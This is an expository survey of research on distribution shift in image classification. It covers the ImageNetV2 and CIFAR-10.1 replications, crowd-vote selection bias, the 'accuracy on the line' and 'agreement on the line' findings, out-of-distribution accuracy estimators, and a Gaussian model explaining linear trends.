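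Recht and colleagues also tested more directly whether developers had tuned their models to the original test images. Five times, they swapped those images for images from the training set, retrained three CIFAR-10 models, and tested them on the newly held-out images. Accuracies ranged from 0.1 points below to 0.8 points above those on the original test, whereas the same three models lost between 4 and 9 points on CIFAR-10.1. If developers had tuned to the original test images, accuracy should have fallen on the swapped images too. The check is imperfect because developers also choose settings that work well on the training images.

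Other explanations accounted for little of the drop in accuracy. About 8 per cent of the old CIFAR-10 test images had near-duplicates in the training set, but these raised the score of a model with 93 per cent accuracy by only 0.6 points. Retuning a network's training settings raised its accuracy on the new test from 85.3 to 85.8 per cent. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, but could not identify why. A network they trained to tell old CIFAR-10 test images from new ones was right at most 53.1 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

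### Noisy votes and the ImageNet drop

Accuracy on the new ImageNet test sets depended heavily on how the images were chosen. Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same Flickr candidates. When they took the ten images per category that workers had selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. When they took images that at least 70 per cent of workers had selected, it was 3.2 points lower. It was 11.8 points lower on the version with matched selection frequencies, which became the standard ImageNetV2. This drop was puzzling because workers had selected the images in this version slightly more often than the original ones, 73 per cent of the time against 71.

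Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to the matching. About ten workers saw each image, so its measured selection frequency was a rough estimate of the share of all workers who would tick it. The errors in these estimates average out over a random group of images, but not over a group chosen by measured frequency.

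Two sets of images can pass the same threshold even though one contains many more doubtful images that passed by chance. In an invented example, suppose that nine in ten workers would tick a clear image and six in ten would tick a doubtful one. With ten workers, a clear image has a 93 per cent chance of getting at least eight ticks, and a doubtful one has a 17 per cent chance. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their pictures, so suppose also that 80 per cent of the old images are clear, but only 20 per cent of the new Flickr candidates are. Among images with at least eight ticks, 4 per cent of the old ones and 42 per cent of the new ones are then doubtful.

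Engstrom and colleagues derive the size of this effect in a simplified model. They describe the true selection frequencies of the candidates by a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β, and those of ImageNet by one with parameters α + 1 and β. If *n* workers judge each image, the matched test set follows the mixture

n/(n + α + β) · p_ImageNet + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · p_Flickr,

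where p_ImageNet and p_Flickr are the two distributions. With α and β both equal to 2 and ten workers, 29 per cent of the new test set still looks like the unfiltered candidates. With 40 workers the share is 9 per cent, and it reaches zero only with infinitely many.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers judge each image. These workers ticked the original ImageNet photographs 85.2 per cent of the time and the ImageNetV2 photographs 80.7 per cent, so the new images were less recognisable. The new workers were also more reliable, which might have affected the comparison, so Engstrom and colleagues looked for the same bias in the original votes. When they repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as the explanation predicts.

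To correct the drop, they reweighted the ImageNetV2 images so that their selection frequencies had the same distribution as ImageNet's. Estimating these frequencies directly from the 40 new votes reduced the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. That figure is still too high because the votes are noisy. A standard correction, which measures how the estimate changes when one worker is left out, reduced it to 4.6 points. A fuller statistical model of the noise gave 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

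The correction therefore removes about 70 per cent of the ImageNet drop. It also removes the evidence that better models lose less accuracy, because the slope falls from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. A slope near 1 is still evidence against heavy overfitting, which would have pushed it well below 1, and the models still lie on a straight line. The correction does not apply to CIFAR-10.1, which had a steeper slope than ImageNet, because Recht and colleagues did not match crowd workers' votes for that benchmark.

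The remaining 3.6 points could come from a genuine shift, from overfitting or from bias that the correction misses. Engstrom and colleagues give an example of such a bias. Workers had to accept the original photographs around 2010 and again in the replication, but the new ones only in the replication. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) explains the drop differently. More of the ImageNetV2 photographs show several things that ImageNet has categories for, such as a desk with a monitor on it. A model that answers "monitor" is marked wrong if the official label is "desk". Workers may also hesitate over cluttered pictures, so the two explanations may overlap and their contributions cannot simply be added.

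The lower scores still reflect a real weakness, because the models do worse on pictures that fewer people recognise at a glance, and such pictures are common outside benchmarks. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt recreated ImageNet by choosing web images using only their captions, not how they looked. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on these images. They attribute this to ImageNet's original selection, which favoured stereotypical views of each object.

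### Human accuracy on the old and new images

If people also made more mistakes on the new images, a lower score would not show a weakness specific to the models. Recht and colleagues asked nine graduate students to label the roughly 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images that the most models had got wrong, 500 from the old test and 115 from the new. The students did not know which test an image came from. Their average accuracy was 77.2 per cent on the old images and 78.0 per cent on the new ones. Four did better on the old images and five on the new.

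With only 115 new images, each student's score is uncertain by about nine points either way, and Recht and colleagues call the study preliminary. For ImageNet, Taori and colleagues cite a later experiment in which people reached similar accuracy on the original test and on ImageNetV2. This is compatible with the lower selection frequencies that Engstrom and colleagues measured, because a crowd worker who skims a grid may pass over an unusual photograph of a throne that a careful person would name correctly. The human results suggest that a good enough classifier could score about equally on both tests, and that bad or unanswerable images alone do not explain the models' drop.

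### Retraining on a different dataset

ImageNetV2 has the same categories as ImageNet, takes its photos from the same website and uses a nearly identical labelling procedure. The models tested on it are also the same, already trained on ImageNet. Their stable ranking might therefore depend on how similar the two tests are. To remove these similarities, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet's training set, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each. They excluded ImageNet's categories, took the images from a large web collection and used software instead of human labellers to match captions to category definitions, so many of the labels are wrong. A network could tell ImageNot images from ImageNet images 97 per cent of the time.

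They then trained nine network architectures from scratch on ImageNot, all of them important in the history of ImageNet, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt. An architecture is the design of a network, without the numbers it learns from training images. Recht and colleagues had run existing models on ImageNetV2 to test whether those learned numbers still worked on new photographs. Salaudeen and Hardt kept only the designs and tested whether the ones that had proved best on ImageNet were also best for learning something else.

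Both kinds of evidence are useful, but for different decisions. An ecologist who wants to train a new classifier on her own photographs needs to know which architecture will learn best, and ImageNot is relevant to that choice. If she downloads a trained classifier and uses it unchanged, ImageNot is little help, because each of its networks was trained and tested on data from the same source. Those tests were in-distribution, so they can't be used to calculate any model's effective robustness.

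All nine architectures ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Their accuracies ranged from 57 to 85 per cent on ImageNet but only from about 40 to 60 per cent on ImageNot. The best network still scored about 1.5 times as high as AlexNet on both datasets. When Salaudeen and Hardt divided every accuracy by AlexNet's and fitted a line relating the results on the two datasets, its slope was 1.01 and the correlation was 0.99.

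They knew the ImageNet order in advance and could have kept adjusting a network until it ranked where they expected. To prevent this, they gave every architecture the same tuning budget and widened the search only if some network failed to train at all. The result is still limited to nine designs, chosen because each had been influential, and most of them are far apart in accuracy. When they trained the same designs on the much smaller CIFAR-10, the order held on average, but the differences among most of the best networks were within the error bars. They also cite an earlier study by Simon Kornblith and colleagues, in which ImageNet accuracy correlated strongly with accuracy on several small, older datasets but the rankings did not replicate cleanly.

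Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that model rankings replicate, unlike accuracy figures, and that the main purpose of a benchmark should be to rank models reliably. On this view, a benchmark can guide research well even if we should not expect the same scores on other data. Freiesleben and Zezulka are more cautious about such inferences. They treat generalizing from ImageNet to other image-classification problems as an extrapolation that needs its own evidence, beyond the statistical conditions that make a test score a fair estimate.

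### Small gains among self-supervised models

New methods usually beat older ones by a small margin, often about one point on ImageNet. In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) tested whether such gains also appear on related datasets. They compared twelve self-supervised models, all with the ResNet-50 architecture. Such models first learn from images without labels, for instance by learning to represent two altered copies of a photograph in the same way. Ozbulak and colleagues trained a final classification layer on ImageNet's labels for each published network, then tested the results without further training. The test sets included ImageNetV2, ImageNet Rendition (objects in other styles) and ImageNet Sketch (drawings without colour or texture).

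| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Rendition (%) | Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1 | 61.4 | 18.9 | 19.2 |
| MoCo | 74.4 | 61.1 | 24.4 | 26.1 |
| BYOL | 73.1 | 59.7 | 20.6 | 21.4 |
| DeepC | 70.0 | 56.7 | 19.0 | 19.6 |
| SimCLR | 67.5 | 52.8 | 15.1 | 15.2 |
| SeLa | 66.5 | 53.4 | 16.8 | 17.4 |

Accuracy on ImageNet correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on ImageNetV2, but at only about 0.6 with accuracy on Rendition and Sketch. Even on ImageNetV2, some models with similar accuracy changed order. For example, SimCLR led SeLa by 1.0 point on ImageNet but trailed it by 0.6 on ImageNetV2. The changes were much larger on the drawings in Rendition and Sketch. DINO, the best of the twelve models on ImageNet, came seventh on Rendition and eighth on Sketch, while MoCo rose from third place to first on both. Rendition covers only 200 of ImageNet's categories, but this cannot be the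 main reason for the changes, because Sketch covers all 1,000 and gave nearly the same order.

These results limit the claim that rankings replicate, but they don't contradict ImageNot. Ozbulak and colleagues moved trained networks to unfamiliar kinds of image, while Salaudeen and Hardt retrained each design on the new data. The twelve models also span less than nine points on ImageNet, compared with 28 for the ImageNot architectures. Correlations are usually lower over a narrow range because the differences between models are small compared with everything else that affects their scores.

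### How large a lead has to be

Part of the answer is sampling error. When two models are tested on the same images, only those that exactly one model classifies correctly contribute to the difference in accuracy. If these are a share *d* of the *n* images, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n). With 10,000 images and a *d* of 15 per cent, a lead must exceed about 0.8 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance at the 95 per cent level. With 2,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10.1, it must exceed about 1.7 points.

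The replications agree with this. Among the ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested, about 230 pairs were no more than 0.8 points apart on the old test, and roughly one in six of these pairs changed order on ImageNetV2. No pair with a larger gap changed order. Among the self-supervised models, the largest lead that reversed on ImageNetV2 was 1.0 point. A lead of more than about one point has therefore been reliable for new photographs collected in the same way, and a smaller one is weak evidence. One point may not be enough for the best models, because many of their remaining errors depend on disputed labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) collected new labels for the ImageNet validation set that allow several right answers per image. Recent gains were substantially smaller by these labels than by the official ones.

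No comparable threshold exists for images of a different kind. BYOL trailed DINO by 2.0 points on ImageNet but beat it by 2.2 on Sketch. DINO's 5.1-point lead over DeepC on ImageNet disappeared on both sets of drawings. Someone choosing among trained models for such images should label a few hundred of the images and compare the models on them, even if one model is several points ahead on ImageNet.

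## Surveys of hundreds of models

ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1 closely imitate the tests they replicate, so the relation between old and new scores might not extend to images that differ more. In 2020, Taori and colleagues studied a wider range of shifts by testing 204 existing ImageNet models under 213 conditions, most of them synthetic. Their collection of results was about a hundred times the size of earlier ones. The models included 78 standard ones that determined the baseline, 86 that used a technique meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on far more than the 1.3 million images of the usual training set.

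### Natural shifts

Four of the seven natural tests use images collected separately from ImageNet: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, and single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. For each test, Taori and colleagues calculated r², the share of the variation in the standard models' OOD accuracy that the fitted line accounts for. It was 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on both ObjectNet and ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 on YTBB-Robust, whose categories match ImageNet's poorly. ImageNet accuracy therefore predicted the standard models' accuracy well even on ObjectNet, which was not designed to resemble ImageNet.

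Most robustness techniques left models close to the line. The table gives examples for ImageNetV2.

| Model | What sets it apart | ImageNet (%) | ρ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories | 76.2 | +2.09 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram images | 85.1 | +1.54 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million Google images, self-training | 88.3 | +1.11 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | 79.2 | −0.23 |
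| BiT-M R101x3 | Larger part of ImageNet | 84.8 | −1.35 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial training | 62.4 | +0.53 |
| ResNet-50 | DeepAugment and AugMix (altered training images) | 75.8 | −0.08 |

The main accurate models above the line were trained on much more data, but they were above it by only one or two points. EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 the baseline predicted. More data did not always help, as the results for the ResNet-101 and BiT-M models show.

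Two further tests use the same videos to measure consistency. The ID score is a model's accuracy on one frame per video. For the OOD score, a model must also correctly classify up to 20 neighbouring frames that look nearly the same to a person. Adversarially trained models had an average ρ of +6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average τ of −8.5 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust, so the ordinary ResNet-50 still did better on the difficult frames. EfficientNet-L2 was the only model with extra data that had both high accuracy and a substantial ρ on these tests (+2.4 and +7.4).

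A few techniques worked on one test but not on others. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images gave a ρ of +5.4 and a τ of +6.3 on the single frames of YTBB-Robust, but its ρ on ImageNetV2 was −0.2. The largest gains came on ImageNet Rendition, which Taori and colleagues analysed separately from the seven main tests. One adversarially trained model had a ρ of +22.7 and a τ of +5.7 on it, and a model trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had a ρ of +11.2. The finding that robustness techniques rarely help applies mainly to ordinary photographs and video frames, since some of the same techniques help considerably with paintings and sculptures.

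### The bend in ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A was the only natural test on which accuracy did not follow a single straight line when plotted against ImageNet accuracy. It consists of downloaded photographs from 200 of ImageNet's categories, selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to 0.5 per cent on ImageNet-A, the same as random guessing. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

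The bend falls at ResNet-50 because that network's mistakes determined which images went into the test. Better models avoid many of those mistakes, so scores beyond that point rise much faster than on ObjectNet or ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues point to a similar case in language. When researchers published SWAG, a test of common-sense reasoning filtered in the same way, the best model scored 59 per cent and a human expert 85. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86. A very low score on a filtered test may therefore depend more on which model was used for filtering than on how hard the images or questions are in general.

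### Synthetic tests as a substitute

New photographs are expensive to collect and label, so it would be useful if artificially altered images could replace them. To check whether they can, Taori and colleagues calculated each non-standard model's effective robustness on synthetic and natural tests and correlated the two.

| Natural test | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to adversarial changes |
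|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

The corruption measure averaged results over many kinds of noise, blur, weather and image compression. Robustness to these corruptions predicted almost nothing about results on ObjectNet and only a little about results on ImageNetV2, but it was a better predictor for video frames. Robustness to adversarial changes had a correlation of 0.84 with consistency across the frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, probably because both require a model to keep its answer when an image changes slightly.

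Some individual corruptions were better predictors than the average. For example, robustness to changes in brightness correlated at up to 0.56 with robustness on ImageNetV2. But a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness had a ρ of −0.28 on ImageNetV2, close to the −0.36 of a comparable network without this training. Robustness to a corruption can therefore help identify robust models even when training on that corruption does little to improve robustness. Taori and colleagues add that adversarial examples are still worth studying for security, whatever their relation to natural shifts.

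### Accuracy on the line

The 2020 survey covered only ImageNet classifiers, nearly all of them neural networks. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues evaluated more than 3,000 models on several tasks. The models included much older methods, such as nearest neighbours, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training images. The table lists the R² of the fitted lines on the probit scale.

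| ID data | OOD data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another replication | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, images taken from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
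| Rendered objects | The same objects on new textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| Camera traps, pretrained models | New camera traps | 0.881 | 66 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | New camera traps | 0.536 | 63 |

Miller and colleagues call this pattern "accuracy on the line". It also held for estimating the position and orientation of rendered objects, so it is not limited to classification. The pattern was weakest for the camera traps, where models pretrained on ImageNet also followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

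They then trained several kinds of model on CIFAR-10, varying settings such as network depth and learning rate. They tested networks after every pass through the training data, and also trained models on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 images. A half-trained network, or one trained on a fiftieth of the images, scored lower on both tests but stayed on the same line. Models with different architectures also stayed on the line. Similarly, Taori and colleagues had found that reducing the ImageNet training set to as little as a thirty-second of its size lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness.

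Miller and colleagues turned this into a testable conjecture. They suggest that, for shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, every model trained in the ordinary way on ID data alone has an OOD accuracy within one percentage point of the line. Taori and colleagues' ImageNetV2 results are broadly compatible with this. Among standard networks, ResNet-50 has a ρ of −0.8, ResNet-152 +0.3 and BN-Inception +1.0.

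A high R² alone does not guarantee such precision. If the OOD accuracies of a group of models have a standard deviation of 1 on the probit scale, which is a very wide range, an R² of 0.99 implies a typical deviation from the line of 0.1, or 2.8 percentage points for models near 80 per cent accuracy. In a subset of these models whose predicted accuracies have a standard deviation of only 0.2, or about six points, the typical deviation is still 0.1, but R² falls to 0.8. A trend that fits a wide range of models almost perfectly can therefore fit rather loosely among the few that a developer would consider using.

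### Cancer tissue and Gaussian noise

The clearest exception in *Accuracy on the Line* is Camelyon17, in which models classify small images of lymph-node tissue from breast-cancer patients by whether they contain tumour tissue. The OOD images come from a hospital that supplied no training data, and hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models with 95 per cent ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than chance, to 95 per cent.

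The differences persisted when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten runs, so they were not just due to luck in individual training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, reduced the variation but did not remove it. Another possible cause is that many images come from the same slide and look alike, so the test set contains less independent information than the same number of unrelated images would. When Miller and colleagues imitated this by filling a CIFAR-10 test set with altered copies of a few images, OOD accuracy became more variable. This makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the variation on Camelyon17 it accounts for.

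The other notable exception is Gaussian noise, a random disturbance of each pixel. When Miller and colleagues added it to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, meaning that it varied together across pixels and colours as the images do. Several other corruptions also gave weak trends on CIFAR-10. Every corruption gave a straighter line on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and Miller and colleagues left the reasons open.

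### Four patterns in 172 pairs

Wenzel and colleagues found in 2022 that the relationship between ID and OOD performance was not usually a straight line. They fine-tuned nine pretrained architectures on datasets from ten tasks, using either all the available images or as few as ten per category. Their 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets included larger shifts than most earlier studies, such as from photographs to sketches.

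On some pairs, the points formed a rising line, as in earlier surveys. On others, nearly all the models had similar ID accuracy, often close to 100 per cent, but very different OOD accuracy, much as on Camelyon17. On some pairs every model did very badly out of distribution, however high its ID accuracy, and on others the points showed no clear trend.

The narrow range of ID scores probably explains part of the difference from *Accuracy on the Line*. Wenzel and colleagues started from good pretrained networks, while Miller and colleagues included models that were barely better than guessing. But Wenzel and colleagues doubt that the ID tests were too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. If they had been, they argue, the same networks should have done best on every OOD dataset, but the order seemed largely random from one pair to the next. A narrow range also can't explain the pairs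 where ID accuracy varied and OOD accuracy stayed near zero.

ID accuracy was nevertheless the best single predictor of OOD accuracy among the measurements they made on ID data, and none of the 172 pairs showed a falling trend. The relationship was also much more consistent when errors were averaged over the pairs. Apart from ties, all nine architectures ranked in the same order on average ID and OOD error. DeiT had the lowest average ID error, at 10.1 per cent, and an average OOD error of 36.4 per cent. DenseNet had the highest averages, at 14.5 and 44.3 per cent. A developer who always picks the model with the best ID score will therefore tend to do well over many applications, but may do badly in a particular one.

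Wenzel and colleagues found that the most reliable way to select a model was by its accuracy on other OOD datasets for the same task, which was a better guide than ID accuracy. For example, a model that will have to classify sketches could be tested on paintings and clip art. By contrast, they found that a network's robustness to the well-known ImageNet shifts added little information beyond its ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

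### Methods designed for new domains

Most of the techniques in these surveys were not designed for training data that come from several known sources, such as five hospitals. Domain-generalisation methods use the source of each example to learn what stays the same across all the sources. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight such methods with ordinary training, which pools the examples and minimises the errors on them. Its test suite, DomainBed, has seven image datasets. The researchers held out each domain in turn, tried 20 combinations of settings per method and repeated the whole study three times, which required training 45,900 networks.

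Ordinary training reached an average OOD accuracy of 67.0 per cent. The best specialised method, CORAL, reached 67.2, and the worst 65.5. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of three rules for choosing settings. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four datasets. On one of these, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7 per cent, compared with 84.5 for the previous best. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that it did better because of a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning, all of which are also standard ways to raise ID accuracy.

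These comparisons correspond to τ, so a method could have raised ρ without beating ordinary training. Better ways of choosing settings could also improve the results. The figures above are for the settings with the best accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, which is an ID test. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead chose settings using images from the test domain, the average accuracy of ordinary training rose to 68.9 per cent, and its accuracy on photographs from new camera traps rose from 47.2 to 52.7 per cent. They do not consider this a fair benchmark, since a developer normally has no labelled images from the new domain, but it shows that the 20 settings included better ones than those chosen with the ID test.

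### Agreement on the line

Checking whether accuracy is on the line normally requires labels for the OOD data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate the line without them. The agreement of two models is the share of examples on which they give the same answer, right or wrong, so it can be measured on unlabelled images. Across many pairs of neural networks, ID and OOD agreement fell on a line whenever ID and OOD accuracy did, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

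Their simplest method follows directly from this. It measures the agreement of each pair of networks h and h′ on both datasets and fits

probit(agr_OOD(h, h′)) ≈ a · probit(agr_ID(h, h′)) + b.

It then uses this line like a baseline curve, to predict a network's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy.

For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. It predicts that a network with 90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 will score 81.4 per cent, close to the 80.6 per cent predicted by the line fitted to real accuracies. The predictions differ more for CIFAR-10.2, at 80.2 per cent from the agreement line and 75.7 from the accuracy line. Both lines fit almost perfectly there, so a close fit to the agreement data doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate.

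A refined version, which needs at least three networks, also uses how often the network being evaluated agrees with each of the others on the OOD data. The last column of the table gives this version's average error.

| OOD data | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 |
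| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 |
| New camera traps | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 |

On Camelyon17 and the camera traps, the agreement points are scattered, so the user can see that ID accuracy is an unreliable guide. Baek and colleagues regard this built-in check as the method's main advantage over other estimators, which lack one. The method also doesn't require a large collection of models. When it was applied to versions of a single network saved during training, its estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

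It is unclear why the two lines coincide. For older methods, such as random forests, agreement could also follow a line, but not the same one as accuracy. A more basic limitation is that agreement cannot reveal an error that all the models share. If every network relies on grass to recognise cows, for instance, they will agree on the new images and all be wrong.

### Estimators on 29 datasets

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the reliability of ten estimators of OOD accuracy that need no OOD labels, using 1,444 models and 29 OOD datasets. Some estimators use agreement, and others use a model's confidence in its answers or how its answers change when an image is altered. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between the estimates and the models' real accuracies, and they counted an estimator as effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

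The agreement method was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other estimator. Its correlation was 0.991 on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 0.996 on ImageNetV2, but 0.508 on new camera traps and −0.637 on Camelyon17, where the models with the highest estimates tended to perform worst. None of the ten estimators was effective on either camera-trap dataset. Most did well on the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the kind of data researchers had usually tested them on.

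The worst results came from three datasets built around a spurious feature. In CelebA, a collection of portraits, most of the blond people in the training data are women, and the OOD test consists of blond men. Models often classify these men as not blond with high confidence, which misleads estimators that rely on confidence. To check whether small subgroups alone caused the problem, Yu and colleagues ran five estimators separately on each category of another dataset without a strong spurious feature, and the estimators did not fail in the same way. Estimators that don't use labels are thus least reliable where a wrong estimate is most likely to hide a serious weakness. ODP-Bench did not include ID accuracy among its ten estimators, so it is unclear how much the better ones improve on ranking models by their ID scores.

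### Models with a common history

The models in these surveys are far from independent. Of the 204 in the 2020 collection, 26 are versions of EfficientNet, and most of the 204 learned from the same ImageNet images. If they rely on the same clues in those images, they may lose accuracy together when the clues change, and so fall on one line. Models trained on other data, or in a very different way, might not fall on that line.

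The surveyed models are also a selected group, because developers mostly publish networks that score well on standard ID tests. A method that gives up some ID accuracy for a better OOD score may therefore never appear in a survey. Taori and colleagues wanted to include distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case among several possible distributions, but knew of no ImageNet model trained that way. A survey can show that existing models follow a trend, but not that every possible model must. Although none of the 172 pairs showed a falling trend, Baek and colleagues cite two other studies that observed negative correlations.

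A survey of finished models also cannot easily separate causes. EfficientNet-L2 and the ResNet-101 below the line used the same collection of 300 million images, but they differ in size, architecture and training method, and EfficientNet-L2 also learned from labels produced by an earlier model. Any of these differences could explain why one has a positive ρ and the other does not. Wenzel and colleagues give a similar warning about their nine architectures. They fine-tuned all nine in the same way, but each had its own pretraining, sometimes with different data.

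Taori and colleagues also selected their tests, choosing the seven natural shifts because other researchers already used them widely. They point out that a model could handle all seven and still fail on others, and that none of the seven measures how well a model works for different demographic groups.

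## Mathematical explanations of the linear trend

The standard theory of distribution shift bounds how much a model's accuracy can change between two distributions, but it does not imply the linear trends found in surveys of models. Deriving those trends requires further assumptions about the shift, the models or both.

### The classical bound

The usual guarantee has the form

|acc_ID(f) − acc_OOD(f)| ≤ d(D, D′),

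where f is a model, D and D′ are the ID and OOD distributions, and d is a distance between them. One common choice is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any single event. "The model answers correctly" is one such event, so its probability cannot change by more than d.

The bound confines all models to a band around the diagonal on which ID and OOD accuracy are equal, but it does not determine where in the band each model falls. If d is 0.15, a model with 80 per cent ID accuracy may score anywhere from 65 to 95 per cent OOD, and a model with 90 per cent ID accuracy may score from 75 to 100 per cent. The model with higher ID accuracy could therefore score up to 35 points higher OOD than the other, or up to 20 points lower.

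The band is wide for real distribution shifts. The weakest model on CIFAR-10 lost 15.4 points on CIFAR-10.1, so d must be at least 0.154, ignoring sampling error. The best network had 98.4 per cent ID accuracy, so the bound can guarantee it an OOD accuracy of only 83.0 per cent at best, but it scored 95.5 per cent. As *Accuracy on the Line* points out, such a bound can make OOD accuracy highly predictable only if OOD accuracy almost equals ID accuracy, while the observed lines run well below the diagonal.

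*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a refinement by Shai Ben-David and colleagues. With error rates in place of accuracies, it says that for every model h in a class H,

error_OOD(h) ≤ error_ID(h) + d_HΔH + λ.

*KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) explains that d_HΔH is determined by the pair of models in H whose rate of disagreement differs most between ID and OOD inputs. It ignores differences between the distributions that no model in H could detect. The other term, λ, is the lowest combined error that a single model in H could reach on both distributions, and measuring it usually requires some labelled OOD data. Both terms are the same for every model in H, so the refined bound still doesn't predict which of two models will do better on OOD data.

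These bounds are loose because they assume so little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep-learning theory, stresses that low ID error carries over to OOD data only under some stated relation between the two distributions.

### A Gaussian model of the shift

Miller and colleagues derive a line from a simple model with two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Each example x is a list of d numbers. In the ID data, x is y·μ plus Gaussian noise, where μ is the centre of one class and −μ the centre of the other. The noise is isotropic, meaning that it has the same variance σ² in every direction. In the OOD data, the centre and the noise level change to

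μ′ = α·μ + s·Δ and σ′ = γ·σ.

Here α rescales the distance between the classes, γ rescales the noise, and Δ is a random direction in which the centre moves by a distance s.

A linear classifier multiplies each of the d numbers by a weight, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total. If θ is the list of weights and ‖θ‖ its length, then

acc_ID = Φ(θᵀμ / (‖θ‖σ)).

The fraction is the distance from a class centre to the classifier's decision boundary, measured in units of the noise. The probit transform undoes Φ, and the same calculation for the OOD data gives

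probit(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · probit(acc_ID) + (s/(γσ)) · cos(θ, Δ),

where cos(θ, Δ) is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the shift direction. Without the cosine term, every linear classifier would lie exactly on a line with slope α/γ. For example, if α/γ is 0.7, an ID accuracy of 80 per cent has a probit of 0.842, which the line maps to 0.589, or about 72 per cent OOD accuracy. An ID accuracy of 95 per cent becomes about 87.5.

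Theorem 1 of *Accuracy on the Line* limits the cosine term. If Δ is independent of θ, then with probability at least 1 − ε the classifier's distance from the line is at most

(s/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/ε) / d).

The proof relies on the fact that a random direction in high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. The squares of the d coordinates of a random unit vector add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√d in size. All directions are equally likely, so the cosine of the angle between Δ and any fixed θ has the same distribution as one of these coordinates. Its typical size is about 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.003 in 100,000. A random shift therefore hardly affects the predictions of any classifier chosen beforehand.

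Suppose that s is 0.5, γ and σ are 1, and ε is 5 per cent. In 100 dimensions, a classifier with a predicted OOD accuracy of 72 per cent could miss that prediction by as much as four to five percentage points. In 100,000 dimensions, the limit is 0.14 points. If 3,000 classifiers must all stay within the limit simultaneously, it rises only to 0.26 points.

The theorem also suggests why training time, training-set size and other settings move models along the line without pushing them off it. Whatever the settings, a classifier trained only on ID data has no information about Δ. In a simulation with 100,000 dimensions, linear classifiers trained with logistic and ridge regression followed the predicted line. So did nearest neighbours and random forests, which are nonlinear methods that the theorem doesn't cover.

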